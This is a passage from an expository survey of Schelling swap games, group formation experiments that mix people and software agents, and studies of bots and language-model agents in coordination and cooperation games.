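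Chauhan and colleagues prove that swaps also stop on every other network if agents need no more than half of their neighbours to be of their own type. A discontent agent then has more neighbours of the other type than of its own, so when two discontent agents of different types swap places, each gets more neighbours of its own type than of the other.

If agents always want a larger share of same-colour neighbours and some places have more neighbours than others, a swap that benefits both agents can reduce the number of same-colour links. *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) gives an example on a square grid with diagonal links, where a corner place has three neighbours and an interior place has eight. A red agent in the corner has only blue neighbours. The blue agent diagonally next to it has five blue neighbours out of eight, or 62.5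 percent. If they swap, the blue agent has two out of three, or 67 percent, and the red agent has two out of eight instead of none. Both agents have a larger share, but their combined number of same-colour links falls from five to four.

Bilò and colleagues worked out what happens on several kinds of network, including when only neighbours may swap:

| Network | Must swaps between any two agents stop? | Is there always a stable placement? | Is there one if only neighbours may swap? |
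|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of neighbours differ by at most one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Square grid, four nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Square grid with diagonals, two types | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trees | No | No | Yes |

So a stable placement may exist even where swaps can cycle, and agents may reach it if they happen to swap in the right order.

### A tree on which nobody settles

Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues (2019), in *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs*, found a tree with ten places that has no stable placement for five red and five blue agents. A root has three branches, and each branch has two leaves at its end:

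```
               root
          /     |     \
    branch   branch   branch
     /  \     /  \     /  \
  leaf leaf leaf leaf leaf leaf
```

At least two of the three branch places must hold agents of the same colour, say red. If each of these two red agents has a blue leaf, one of them can swap with the other's blue leaf. The red agent moves to a leaf whose only neighbour is red, so its share rises to 1. The blue agent had no blue neighbour and now has one.

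To avoid this, one of the two red agents must have two red leaves. That accounts for four of the five reds, so the other red branch has at least one blue leaf. If the root is blue, this blue leaf and the red agent with two red leaves both gain by swapping. If the root is red, all the other agents are blue, including the third branch. The root agent then has two red neighbours out of three, and it gains by swapping with a blue leaf of the second red branch, where its only neighbour will be red. The blue agent gains too, because at the root it has the third branch as a blue neighbour. So some pair always wants to swap.

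The same ten agents can settle if only neighbours may swap. A stable placement comes from filling the tree branch by branch from the leaves up, using all the red agents first. One branch and its leaves are then red, the second branch is blue with two red leaves, and everyone else is blue. A blue agent that swapped with a red neighbour would have no blue neighbours, so it refuses. Bilò and colleagues prove that this method works on every tree and for any number of types. The placement would not last if distant agents could also swap, because a red leaf on the second branch and the blue agent at the root would both gain by changing places.

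Similar problems arise when agents can move to empty places, because they need nobody's agreement to move. Elkind and colleagues show that stable placements always exist on paths, rings and stars, but not on every tree. One of their examples has 11 places and five agents of each type, and someone wants to move into the empty place however the agents are arranged. Deciding whether a stable placement exists on a general network is NP-complete, whether agents move to empty places or swap.

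*Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who ignore type and care only about how many neighbours they have, like office workers who differ in how much company they want. Swaps between such agents always stop, on any network and with any such preferences. When two people exchange offices, everyone else has as many neighbours as before, so each swap benefits two people and harms nobody. This helps to explain what goes wrong in Schelling's setting, where a swap also matters to the people left behind because a neighbour of one type has replaced a neighbour of the other.

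Even without types, agents can keep moving to empty places forever, because each move can change how many neighbours other agents have. Suppose two agents share a row of four places, and one wants a neighbour while the other wants to be alone. Whenever they are side by side, the one who wants to be alone can move away, and the other can then move next to it again.

### Stable placements that serve agents badly

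A single agent in an important position can keep a poor placement stable. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, one place is at the centre of a star and all the others are linked only to it. Eighteen agents are red and two are blue, with a blue agent at the centre. Every red agent then has a share of zero, and the shares of all 20 add up to about 1.05. With a red agent at the centre, they would add up to almost 18. But the blue agent at the centre refuses to swap with a red one, because it would lose its one blue neighbour.

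With two types, such extreme losses occur only when the groups differ in size. Bilò and colleagues prove that if both types have equally many agents, the best possible total is at most three times the total in any stable placement. With three or more types, extreme losses can occur even when the groups are equal in size. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with two agents of each type in which a placement is stable although nobody has a neighbour of their own type.

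These totals measure only how much agents live among their own type, so a high total usually means a separated population. Agarwal and colleagues also count the agents who have at least one neighbour of another type. By that measure, even the most mixed stable placement is often much less mixed than the most mixed placement possible on the network. On a line, the two differ by at most a small constant factor.

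Complete separation can also emerge among agents who like an even mix best. Suppose two districts each have five red and five blue residents, and enough empty homes for anyone who wants to move. Everyone values living in an evenly mixed district at 1 and living entirely among their own type at 0.8. The value falls towards 0 as their own type becomes a small minority, and it changes linearly between these points. Everyone starts with a value of 1, so nobody wants to move.

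Now suppose two reds move by chance from the first district to the second. The first then has three reds and five blues, and the second has seven reds and five blues. A red still in the first district gets 0.75 and would get about 0.95 by moving to the second. A blue in the second gets 0.83 and would get 0.93 by moving to the first. Each move makes the next one more attractive, until all the reds live in one district and all the blues in the other. Everyone then gets 0.8, and no one can do better by moving alone, because they would be the only one of their type in the other district.

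The lopsided preference drives this, since residents who cannot have an even mix would rather be in the majority than in the minority. *Cities at Play* (2026) recounts an analysis which found that such preferences often lead to stable separation that leaves residents worse off than they could have been. If the value residents placed on a neighbourhood had risen in proportion to the share of their own type, their individual moves would have matched the collective interest, and they would have wanted the separation.

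## How people form groups by exchanging places

Agents in a swap game exchange places only when both get a better neighbourhood. In *Role of risk and information in a group formation experiment* (Bhattacharya, Takko and colleagues, 2018), people instead exchanged places for a shared reward. The players were divided equally into red, green and blue, and their task was to gather each colour into a single cluster. A player could therefore help the group by giving up a good place.

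Bhattacharya and colleagues use an exchange of places to represent dropping old friends and making new ones. But people can often add a friend without losing any, whereas a player who swaps places with a neighbour stays linked to that neighbour and usually loses all its other neighbours.

### One round of the game

On red's turn, each red player may ask one green or blue neighbour to exchange places, or stay put. Green and blue players who receive requests may accept one or refuse them all, and every pair that agrees exchanges places. Green players send the requests in the next round and blue players in the one after. Players cannot ask someone of their own colour because the exchange would leave the state of the game unchanged, as Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) explain in *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*.

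Players see their neighbours' colours, the size of their own cluster and the size of each neighbour's cluster. They also see the size of the largest cluster of each colour and the group's overall progress, but not how the rest of the network is arranged.

Progress is the average size of the largest cluster of each of the three colours, divided by the number of players per colour. If there are eight players of each colour and the largest clusters have eight, six and four members, the average is six and progress is 75 percent. Smaller clusters don't count, so two lone red players who find each other add nothing to the score if red already has a cluster of four.

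Players earned cinema tickets according to a score based on this progress. The score counted all colours equally, so a red player benefited as much when green's largest cluster gained a member as when red's did.

Moving is risky because a player who asks to exchange places knows how large the neighbour's cluster is, but not who else is next to the neighbour's place. A red player may leave a cluster of five and arrive among green and blue players. If that player was the only connection between two parts of the red cluster, leaving also splits the cluster. Other players move in the same round, so a place that looks good may no longer be good when the player arrives.

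### Nine games in Finland

Thirty volunteers played nine games at Aalto University in 2017, five with 24 players and four with 30. The network was a six-by-four or six-by-five grid whose opposite edges were joined, so each player had four neighbours. Three long-range links gave six players a fifth neighbour. A game lasted at most 21 rounds, so the players of each colour could send requests up to seven times.

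The experimenters tried to start each game with no two neighbours of the same colour, but the long-range links sometimes joined players of the same colour, so some games began with a few clusters of two. When all 30 players are alone in their clusters, progress is 10 percent.

| Players | Games | Solved within 21 rounds | Average rounds in solved games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 30 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

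The largest clusters grew quickly at first. In one game with 30 players, the three largest clusters together contained about 27 players, or about 90 percent, after eight rounds. The rest took until round 21 to join. Players had little to lose by moving while they were alone or in pairs, but as the clusters grew, players sent fewer requests and accepted a smaller share of those they received.

Progress also slowed near the end of Coviello and colleagues' pairing game. In both games, the last few players may be far from where they need to be, with people between them who are already well placed.

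### Breaking up a complete cluster

A row of three red and three green players shows why the final stage can be slow:

```
Start             red  red  green  green  green  red     83%
First exchange    red  red  green  green  red    green   67%
Second exchange   red  red  green  red    green  green   67%
Third exchange    red  red  red    green  green  green  100%
```

The percentages show progress. At the start, the green cluster is complete and one red player, at the end, is cut off. That player can move only by exchanging places with the green player beside it. The exchange would leave the green player alone instead of in a cluster of three, and the red player would still be alone, so the score would fall. The only other exchange possible at the start would also lower the score. As in the colouring deadlocks, the group must accept a worse state before reaching a better one.

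The players did this in round 14 of the game that had reached 90 percent early. A red player was alone, while the green cluster had all ten of its members. The red player exchanged places with a green player, which broke up the green cluster and left that green player alone for the next two rounds. The players then rearranged themselves quickly and finished the game.

Bhattacharya and colleagues think that players in large clusters noticed others trapped nearby and moved to help them because they understood the collective goal. The shared reward gave them a reason to help. If the green player had cared only about the size of their own cluster, they would have refused to move.

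Coviello and colleagues' pairing game did not require this kind of sacrifice. They found that people who had a partner almost never left unless an unpaired neighbour proposed to them, and called this behaviour prudence. Accepting such a proposal replaces one pair with another, so prudent players can help others move around without reducing the number of pairs. In the group formation game, however, a player who never risked a temporary loss could leave others stuck.

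### A formula for asking to move

Bhattacharya and colleagues then looked for a rule that could reproduce the players' decisions. They started from probability matching, in which people choose each option as often as they expect it to be right. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one that pays off 70 percent of the time and one that pays off 30 percent. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70 percent of the time. Someone who matches probabilities presses it 70 percent of the time and the other button 30 percent, and wins 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

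In the group formation game, a player can stay put or ask a neighbour of another colour to exchange places. Staying has a weight of 1, and the weight of each request depends on how likely it seems to help the group, compared with staying. The probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the weights from how often players in similar surroundings made each choice. For the 30-player games, the weight of asking a particular neighbour is

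exp(2.61 − 4.06 × own cluster − 3.80 × neighbour's cluster + 2.91 × average for the neighbour's colour).

Each cluster size is a fraction of the maximum, so a cluster of five counts as 0.5. The last term is the average cluster size of the player's neighbours who have the same colour as the neighbour in question, including that neighbour.

The first number sets how ready players are to move in general. When everyone is alone, a player with four neighbours of other colours has a 97 percent chance of asking one of them to exchange places. The coefficient of −4.06 means that players in larger clusters are more reluctant to leave. Each additional member reduces the weight of every request by about a third.

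The other two coefficients guide the choice of neighbour. Players prefer to ask someone in a small cluster, especially if they also have a neighbour of that person's colour in a large cluster. The exchange would then move that person next to the large cluster. If a player has only one neighbour of a colour, the average equals that neighbour's cluster size and the two terms nearly cancel. The choice therefore depends mostly on how much the clusters of same-coloured neighbours differ in size.

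Suppose a red player in a cluster of five has two green neighbours, one in a cluster of seven and the other in a cluster of two. A third neighbour is blue and belongs to a cluster of four, and the fourth is red. The average for green is 4.5, or 0.45 as a fraction of the maximum. The weight of asking the green player in the cluster of two is then

exp(2.61 − 4.06 × 0.5 − 3.80 × 0.2 + 2.91 × 0.45) = exp(1.13) ≈ 3.09.

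The same calculation for the other neighbours gives these probabilities:

| Option | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the green player in the cluster of seven | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Ask the blue player in the cluster of four | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Ask the green player in the cluster of two | 3.09 | 0.53 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0.17 |

The red player's most likely choice would move the green player out of the cluster of two and next to the cluster of seven, which would become a cluster of eight. This would leave the green player's former partner alone, but the red player cannot see that. With the same neighbours to choose from, the red player's chance of staying put would be 6 percent in a cluster of two and 51 percent in a cluster of nine.

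A second formula of the same form gives the probability that a player accepts a request. Suppose a lone red player asks to swap with a green player whose cluster contains all ten green players. If the green player has no other red neighbours, the estimates for the 30-player games give about a 22 percent chance of acceptance. If the green player also has a red neighbour in a cluster of nine, the chance rises to about 69 percent, because the swap would place the lone player next to that cluster. Bhattacharya and colleagues based this formula on cases with a single request, which made up about 70 percent of all cases. When players received two requests, the sizes of the requesters' clusters had no significant effect on which request they accepted.

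*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that people normally match probabilities. Even if the paper is right, the formula can still describe how often players made each choice. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that it could equally represent a log-linear rule, in which people usually choose what seems best but sometimes make mistakes. In that case, the weights would not show how likely players thought each move was to help.

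### Simulated players and the stability rule

Agents following these formulas, with coefficients estimated from all nine games, solved 82 percent of 500 simulated games with 24 agents and 66 percent of 500 with 30. Their average progress at the end was 98 percent in the smaller games and 95 percent in the larger ones. People solved all five of their smaller games and three of their four larger ones, but nine games are too few to show that people played better than the agents. If people had the same 82 percent chance of solving each smaller game, they would solve all five about 37 percent of the time.

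The simulated agents also needed a rule that was not part of the formulas, because those in large clusters requested harmful exchanges more often than people did. Suppose a player in a cluster of nine can ask only one neighbour, who belongs to a cluster of nine in another colour. The formula for the 30-player games gives a 14 percent chance of a request, although the exchange would probably damage both clusters. Over many rounds, such requests could keep breaking up clusters that were almost complete.

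Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore added a stability rule that forbids requests between two agents whose clusters both exceed 60 percent of the maximum size. In a 30-player game, the rule applies when both clusters have at least seven members. A lone agent can still ask a member of a large cluster to move, so the rule doesn't prevent exchanges like the one in round 14.

The rule increased the share of games that the agents solved but hardly changed their average progress. In a game with 30 agents, progress is 97 percent when only one agent is outside its colour's main cluster, but the game is still unsolved. Preventing a few damaging exchanges can therefore greatly increase the number of solved games. The 82 and 66 percent figures partly reflect the rule, which the researchers added, as well as the behaviour they estimated from people's choices.

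### How cautious the players were

Bhattacharya and colleagues used the simulations to test whether people were too cautious or not cautious enough. They varied how strongly agents avoided leaving large clusters when sending requests, and kept the other coefficients as estimated. Agents who left too readily broke up the clusters they had formed, while agents who were too reluctant stopped moving, which left others trapped. Groups of 30 did best when the coefficient for the requester's own cluster was near −5. The estimate from all nine games was −4.68, with a margin of error of 0.41, so Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that people's perception of risk was close to optimal.

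This match is striking, but "optimal" here means only the best value of one coefficient when all agents behave alike and the other coefficients stay fixed. The simulations also included the stability rule, which prevented some of the riskiest requests. Without that rule, the best coefficient might have been more negative, and people would have looked less cautious by comparison.

The coefficient also does not directly measure what players thought about risk. Someone in a large cluster may stay put because leaving seems risky, or because no available exchange would help anyone. Either reason would make requests rarer as clusters grow. To separate them, an experiment could vary how much players lose when they leave a cluster while keeping their possible exchanges the same.

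### How well they used what they could see

People chose the right kind of neighbour more often than they would have by chance, but not as often as they could have. When Bhattacharya and colleagues made agents respond more strongly to differences between their neighbours' clusters, the agents progressed further and solved more games. In the example with the red player, doubling both coefficients for neighbours' clusters would raise the chance of asking the green player in the cluster of two from 53 to 73 percent. Takko's master's thesis on the experiment, *Study on modelling human behavior in cooperative games*, similarly concludes that people were close to optimal in their perception of risk but not in the rationality of their choices.

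Part of this shortfall may come from fitting one formula to all the players. If some people respond strongly to their neighbours' cluster sizes and others hardly at all, a single formula can make the typical player look less responsive than they are. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested models of the requests that gave each person their own coefficients. On average, the effect of the requester's own cluster was nearly 50% larger than in the single-formula model, the effect of the neighbour's cluster was about 25% larger, and the effect of the average for the neighbour's colour was about 10% larger.

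People also differed greatly in their general willingness to move. Someone one standard deviation above the average gave each request about three times as much weight as the average person. The near-optimal caution therefore describes the players as a group, and some individuals may have been far too cautious or not cautious enough.

Players may also have used information that the formula leaves out, so a choice that looks careless from the cluster sizes alone may have been a good one. They could see the largest cluster of each colour, so they knew when their own colour was complete. They could also remember earlier rounds. For example, a player who had just left a place next to several green players would know where to send a green neighbour, even if those players were no longer visible. Takko and colleagues suggest that adding memory and guesses about the wider network could make the model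 more accurate.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the pace of group formation depends mainly on how players use local information. The simulations support this for agents that follow the formula, but the experiment doesn't test it, because everyone had the same kind of information in every game. If some groups had played without seeing the largest clusters, or without seeing the sizes of their neighbours' clusters, the results would have shown more directly which information people needed.

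### How far the results extend

All nine games came from one session with one pool of volunteers. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have different coefficients, although they expect the broad pattern to hold. The players took part in several games, so the results are not independent, and one unusually patient or careless person could affect many of them.

Because the same people played repeatedly, they could have learned from one game to the next. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the players' choices across the nine games and found no significant change. The strongest sign of a change came from comparing requests in the first five games with those in the last four (*P* = 0.07). With so few games, some learning could easily have gone undetected.

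The high success rate also depends on the choice of network. Bhattacharya and colleagues first ran simulations to find a network that players could solve in a limited number of rounds but not too easily. Networks with separate communities created bottlenecks, and games with more colours took much longer. The researchers also expected people to find it harder to keep track of their position if their number of neighbours changed with every move. The results therefore show that people can form groups by exchanging places on a small, regular network, but not how often they would succeed on a larger or less regular one.

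The collective reward more seriously limits what the experiment can show about self-interest. The green player who gave up a place in a complete cluster could expect to benefit if the red player then found the others. If each person's pay had depended only on the size of their own cluster, a member of a complete cluster could only have lost by moving. The lone red player would have had to offer something in return, but the rules allowed neither payments nor promises.

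## People and software agents in the same group formation game

In the nine games at Aalto University, every player earned money for the progress of all three colours. In a second experiment there, Takko and colleagues used a reward that favoured a player's own colour. They replaced half the people with software agents in nine of the 13 games. The agents followed the formulas fitted to the first experiment, so they moved as if everyone still shared a single goal.

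### A reward for the player's own team

Each colour was a team of ten, and all its members earned the same points:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Own team has a cluster of at least six | 5 |
| Own team has a cluster of nine or ten | 7 more |
| Another team has a cluster of nine or ten | 4 for each such team |

A player could earn up to 5 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 20 points in a game, 12 from their own team's clusters and 8 from the other two teams' clusters. Players lost points if a cluster shrank below the required size.

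No team gained from another team's failure, and a team could sometimes raise its own score by helping another. Suppose red's cluster has all ten members, green's has eight, and a red player stands between the green cluster and a ninth green player. If the red player swaps places with that green player and ends up cut off from the red cluster, red still has nine members together and keeps its 12 points. Green now has nine as well, which earns every red player another 4. But if red's cluster had started with only nine members, red would lose 7 points and gain 4 from the same move.

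Players received one cinema ticket for taking part in a session of up to three games, and a second if they collected at least 27 points. A team that reached nine every time could collect 36 points in three games without help, but only 24 in two, so to reach 27 in two games it needed another team to succeed at least once. The third game was cancelled if everyone had 27 points after two, which gave players who wanted to finish early a further reason to help.

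### Four combinations of people and agents

Thirty volunteers played the 13 games in four hours. A game lasted at most 15 rounds, so each colour could send requests five times. All 30 people played the first four games together. The experimenters then split them into two sets of 15 and filled the other 15 places in each set's games with agents, without telling anyone until the end. One set played in three evenly mixed teams, and the other played with one team of people, one mixed team and one team of agents. Takko and colleagues also simulated 100 games with agents alone.

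| Setup | Teams | Games | Requests per game | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Three teams of ten people | 4 | 61 | Maximum in every game |
| Evenly mixed teams | Five people and five agents in each | 5 | 90 | Lowest average |
| One team of each kind | Ten people; five and five; ten agents | 4 | 86 | Somewhat above the evenly mixed teams |
| Agents alone | Three teams of ten agents | 100 simulated | 61 | Above both setups with people and agents, below people alone |

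Takko and colleagues had expected a different ranking. Their simulations suggested that groups with agents would finish sooner, because the agents would keep moving when people became cautious.

In the first experiment, people solved only three of the four games of this size, but nearly everyone started those games alone. The new people-only games started with some clusters already in place, and one began with clusters of seven, four and two. They therefore don't show that the new reward worked better than the old one.

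The agents did little harm as measured by tickets. People playing without agents needed only two games in each of their two sessions, as did people who played with one team of each kind. Only one session, with evenly mixed teams, needed a third game before everyone had enough points.

### Why the agents may have held the groups back

One likely cause is that the agents' formulas did not include the point scheme. A person in a cluster of nine could see that the team would lose 7 points if a member left, but the formulas gave a cluster of nine only slightly more value than a cluster of eight. The stability rule stopped agents from sending requests between two large clusters, but an agent could still leave a cluster of nine by swapping places with someone in a small one.

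The wrong goal cannot be the whole explanation, because 30 agents with the same formulas outscored mixed groups of agents and people. If the difference is real, it must come from how agents and people affected each other.

Takko and colleagues also blame the agents' higher activity, which broke up clusters that were already earning points. Their totals imply that in the nine games with both people and agents, people sent about 350 requests and agents about 450, or 2.6 and 3.3 per player in each game. But people also sent more requests in these games than in the earlier ones without agents, where they sent about two each, the same as agents did in games without people. Some of the extra requests may therefore have come from slow progress, since a longer game gives everyone more turns.

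In the first experiment, human players accepted fewer requests as their clusters grew. Under the point scheme, they still sent fewer requests as their cluster grew, but they became more willing to accept them once it had passed a size that earned points. Takko and colleagues interpret this as players sending requests to improve their own cluster and accepting them to help other teams.

People accepted requests more readily in the games with agents than in those without. This could have broken up some useful clusters, but it looks more like a response to the other teams' difficulties than a cause of them. When other teams are behind, a player whose points are safe has more to gain by accepting a request.

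Takko and colleagues attribute the evenly mixed teams' poor results to more frequent exchanges between two agents. This is hard to judge because the setup that did better, with one team of each kind, offered fewer chances for exchanges between two people as well as between two agents. When all three teams are evenly mixed, 75 of the 300 pairs of players from different teams consist of two agents, and another 75 consist of two people. With one team of each kind, both numbers fall to 50.

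### Which conclusions hold up

Four or five games per setup is a very small sample. If people alone had only an 80 percent chance of reaching the maximum in each game, they would still reach it four times in a row about 41 percent of the time. The starting positions also varied from game to game, and a few difficult ones could have lowered a setup's average.

The order of play also matters, because everyone played without agents first and with them later. Practice should have improved the later games, so it can't explain why they went worse, but tiredness could. Takko and colleagues limited the session to four hours partly because they feared that fatigue would affect decisions. Alternating the setups would have separated the effect of the agents from the effect of playing later in the session.

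The comparison between the two kinds of team is weaker still, because different people played in each, and one set of 15 may have been better at the game. Takko and colleagues call the difference significant in one place, minor in another and a hint in a third, but report no statistical test of it.

The experiment also tested only one kind of agent, with fixed coefficients, no memory and no knowledge of the point scheme. Other agents could have been fitted to how people played under the new reward, using data from the four opening games. Comparing those agents with the old ones would have shown whether the problem was the agents' goal or the presence of agents at all.

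The experiment supports fairly modest conclusions. People understood the point scheme and helped other teams when it was safe. These particular agents probably made the game harder for the people playing with them. The experiment could hardly have shown that agents improve the final score, since people alone reached the maximum every time. It does show that agents can do well among themselves and still work poorly with people, even when their rules come from human play.

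The claim that people became less averse to risk because of the agents is doubtful. The players did not know agents were present, their overall activity did not differ significantly between setups, and the state of the other teams had changed. The advice to give people more control in mixed systems also goes further than the evidence, because both setups with agents had 15 people and neither gave those people additional powers.

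Takko and colleagues suggest that cooperative agents might be useful if teams had nothing to gain by helping one another. This is plausible because agents would then be the only players to give up a good place, but nobody tested this.

### If the players had known

The players could not tell agents from people, so the experiment measured only their response to how the agents behaved. Knowing which players are agents can also have a considerable effect. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal, so the third could end up with nothing. Everyone was human, but the screen presented some players to the others as AI.

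In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18 percent less than the other players. They were part of the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for the others, but most of the earnings gap arose because they received less when they were included. Describing the AI as acting for a human made little difference.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a contrasting result from a public goods experiment in which three people played with one bot, labelled either human or AI. The group's behaviour, but not the label, predicted how much people cooperated. The result may differ from those in bargaining partly because players saw only anonymous totals and could not single out the bot, whereas a player in bargaining can offer less to one particular opponent.

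The group formation game is closer to bargaining in that a player accepts or refuses a request from a particular neighbour. If people had known which players were agents, they might have refused the agents' requests more often and left them without a group. They might also have learned sooner which neighbours to expect odd requests from.

### The best share of agents in a social dilemma

Takko and colleagues always replaced half the people with agents, so their experiment cannot show whether fewer agents would have done better. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) study the share of agents mathematically in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*. They use a prisoner's dilemma with simulated people.

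Each ordinary individual either cooperates with all its neighbours, at a cost *c* per neighbour, or defects. A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit *b*. From time to time, one individual copies the action of an ordinary neighbour, and is slightly more likely to copy one with a higher payoff. Bots occupy a random share of the positions and never change. A neutral bot gives its neighbours nothing. A reciprocating bot treats cooperators as a cooperator would and defectors as a defector would, so a cooperating neighbour earns *b* − *c* from it and a defecting one earns 0.

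Suppose everyone has *k* neighbours. Without bots, cooperation is the more common action in the long run only if *b*/*c* is greater than *k*. When it is smaller, Fu and colleagues find that reciprocating bots can make cooperation the more common action if their share exceeds

*p*\* = (*kc*/*b* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

With four neighbours, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this is (4 × ½ − 1)/3, or one third. For neutral bots, dividing the result by *c*/*b* gives two thirds.

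A bot that does nothing can help cooperation by occupying positions that defectors could otherwise use to exploit cooperators. It also leaves individuals with fewer ordinary neighbours, and cooperation spreads more easily in small neighbourhoods. Reciprocating bots help more because they raise cooperators' payoffs, which makes cooperators more attractive to copy.

Beyond some point, adding more bots hinders cooperation. An individual with four ordinary neighbours can copy the most successful of them. If bots replace three of the four, it can copy only the remaining one, however badly that neighbour is doing. Higher payoffs then no longer help cooperation spread, and clusters of cooperators become isolated from the defectors who might have copied them. If bots fill nearly the whole network, the ordinary individuals are about as likely to cooperate as to defect.

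Fu and colleagues simulated a network of 800 positions with four neighbours each and a benefit 3.5 times the cost. Their formula gives these long-run levels of cooperation for the same values:

| Share of bots | Cooperation with neutral bots | Cooperation with reciprocating bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 20% | 51% | 69% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 60% | 55% | 73% |
| 80% | 53% | 61% |

In the simulations, too, cooperation was highest when bots made up 40 to 50 percent of the network. The formula assumes a large number of ordinary individuals, so it is less accurate above 50 percent. It also assumes that payoffs only weakly influence whom people copy. The best share depends on the cost of cooperating and the type of bot.

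### Why the result may not carry over to coordination

Unlike cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, stag hunters need no protection once enough of their neighbours hunt stag. Suppose some agents on a network always hunt stag, and people play best responses to their neighbours. Replacing another person with such an agent can only give the remaining people more reason to hunt stag, so there are never too many agents. By contrast, the peak in Fu and colleagues' model depends on people learning by imitation and running out of people to imitate.

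Other models of coordination have such a limit. In *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) report that a minority of agents is enough to produce full cooperation in a stag hunt, but that adding more can disrupt it. So whether there is a best share of agents depends on the game, how people revise their choices, and what the agents do.

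Wang, Phi and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality*, fix the share of machines and ask which links would lead the most players to hunt stag. People and machines follow the log-linear rule, but the machines make fewer errors. In the best arrangements, the chance of a link between two players depends only on whether each is a person or a machine. The proof requires errors frequent enough that play settles at the same average level of stag hunting wherever it starts, so the population cannot get stuck on the worse convention.

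Neither theory describes the game at Aalto, where players changed places rather than choosing actions. Both measure how many individuals choose the better action, not whether players of one colour are connected.

### Experiments that vary the share

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on mixed groups, treats the idea that performance peaks at an intermediate share of AI as a prediction still to be tested. Experiments so far have shown no common pattern.

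Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people and language model agents in groups of 24. Members met in random pairs and earned more when they described a shape in similar words. Compared with a group of people alone, final agreement was 8 percent higher with three agents, 23 percent lower with eight and 14.5 percent lower with twelve. With 18 agents it was high again, so agreement was lowest at the middle shares of agents. Judging by the participant numbers, each share was tested in only one group, so some of these differences may be differences between groups. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller language model for the eight agents, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73 on their scale, a change about as large as any difference between shares.

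Mixing people and language models does not always bring a group closer together. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), participants on a five-by-five grid read their neighbours' statements about the health risks of red meat and rewrote the one they thought the group would agree with. Opinions ended up least divided when half the participants were language models, with a score of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for people alone and an average of 0.36 for language models alone. But the first two figures come from one run each, and the 21 runs with language models alone varied so much that neither 0.20 nor 0.45 would have been unusual among them. In a different task, rewriting stories on a network, mixed groups produced more diversity than either people or language models alone, according to *Using LLMs to Advance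 the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (2025).

The best-replicated of these experiments also paid people according to their own results. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 20 choose between two roads for 40 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of players on the same road, so the less crowded road was faster. Before each choice, a message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might switch to it. Nearly all the language-model agents reacted to the warning by avoiding that road.

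| Agents among the 20 players | People choosing the named road | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min |
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

With up to ten agents, the overall average travel time barely changed, because people made up for the agents' one-sided choices by taking the other road. With 15 agents, there were too few people to do this. Even if all five people take the other road, the 15 agents sharing one road each need 20 + 80 × ¾ = 80 minutes.

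Ezaki and colleagues ran eight sets of three groups, with a different number of agents in each group of a set. In all eight sets, road use became more uneven as agents were added. Some sets shared recruitment periods, so the statistical evidence is weaker than eight independent repetitions would provide. The people knew that some players were AI, but not which ones or how many. On average, they guessed that agents made up 63 percent of the group when the true figure was 25 percent. They still learned to take the road that the agents avoided, so people can adapt to agents without identifying them.

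On the roads, people adapted to the agents by doing the opposite of what the agents did, and they benefited from the agents' mistakes. In Takko and colleagues' mixed teams, however, people needed the agents of their own colour to join the same cluster. When an agent moved away from the cluster, its human teammates lost points, and they could not play without it.

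## How conventions unite or divide populations of people and language models

Many conventions are arbitrary. Any name for a new object works equally well once everyone uses it, so payoffs alone cannot predict which name a population will adopt, or whether it will adopt only one. The naming game models how agents settle this by meeting in pairs. According to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*, Luc Steels devised the original game to study language, and Baronchelli and colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2006. Each agent starts with an empty list of words, and every meeting follows the same steps:

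1. A random agent speaks to one of its neighbours.
2. The speaker picks a word from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener does not have the word, the listener adds it.
4. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words.

Suppose Ann invents "blip" and says it to Ben, and Cal then invents "zorn" and says it to Ben. Ben now has both words on his list. If he speaks to Ann and happens to pick "blip", both keep only that word. If he picks "zorn", Ann adds it to her list, and both words stay in use. The game ends when everyone has the same single word.

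Most experiments use a version in which both members of a pair choose a name at the same time and earn points if the names match. Players rely on their memory of earlier meetings instead of a word list. This is a coordination game with many equally good actions, and nobody earns anything extra if the whole population agrees.

### People naming faces

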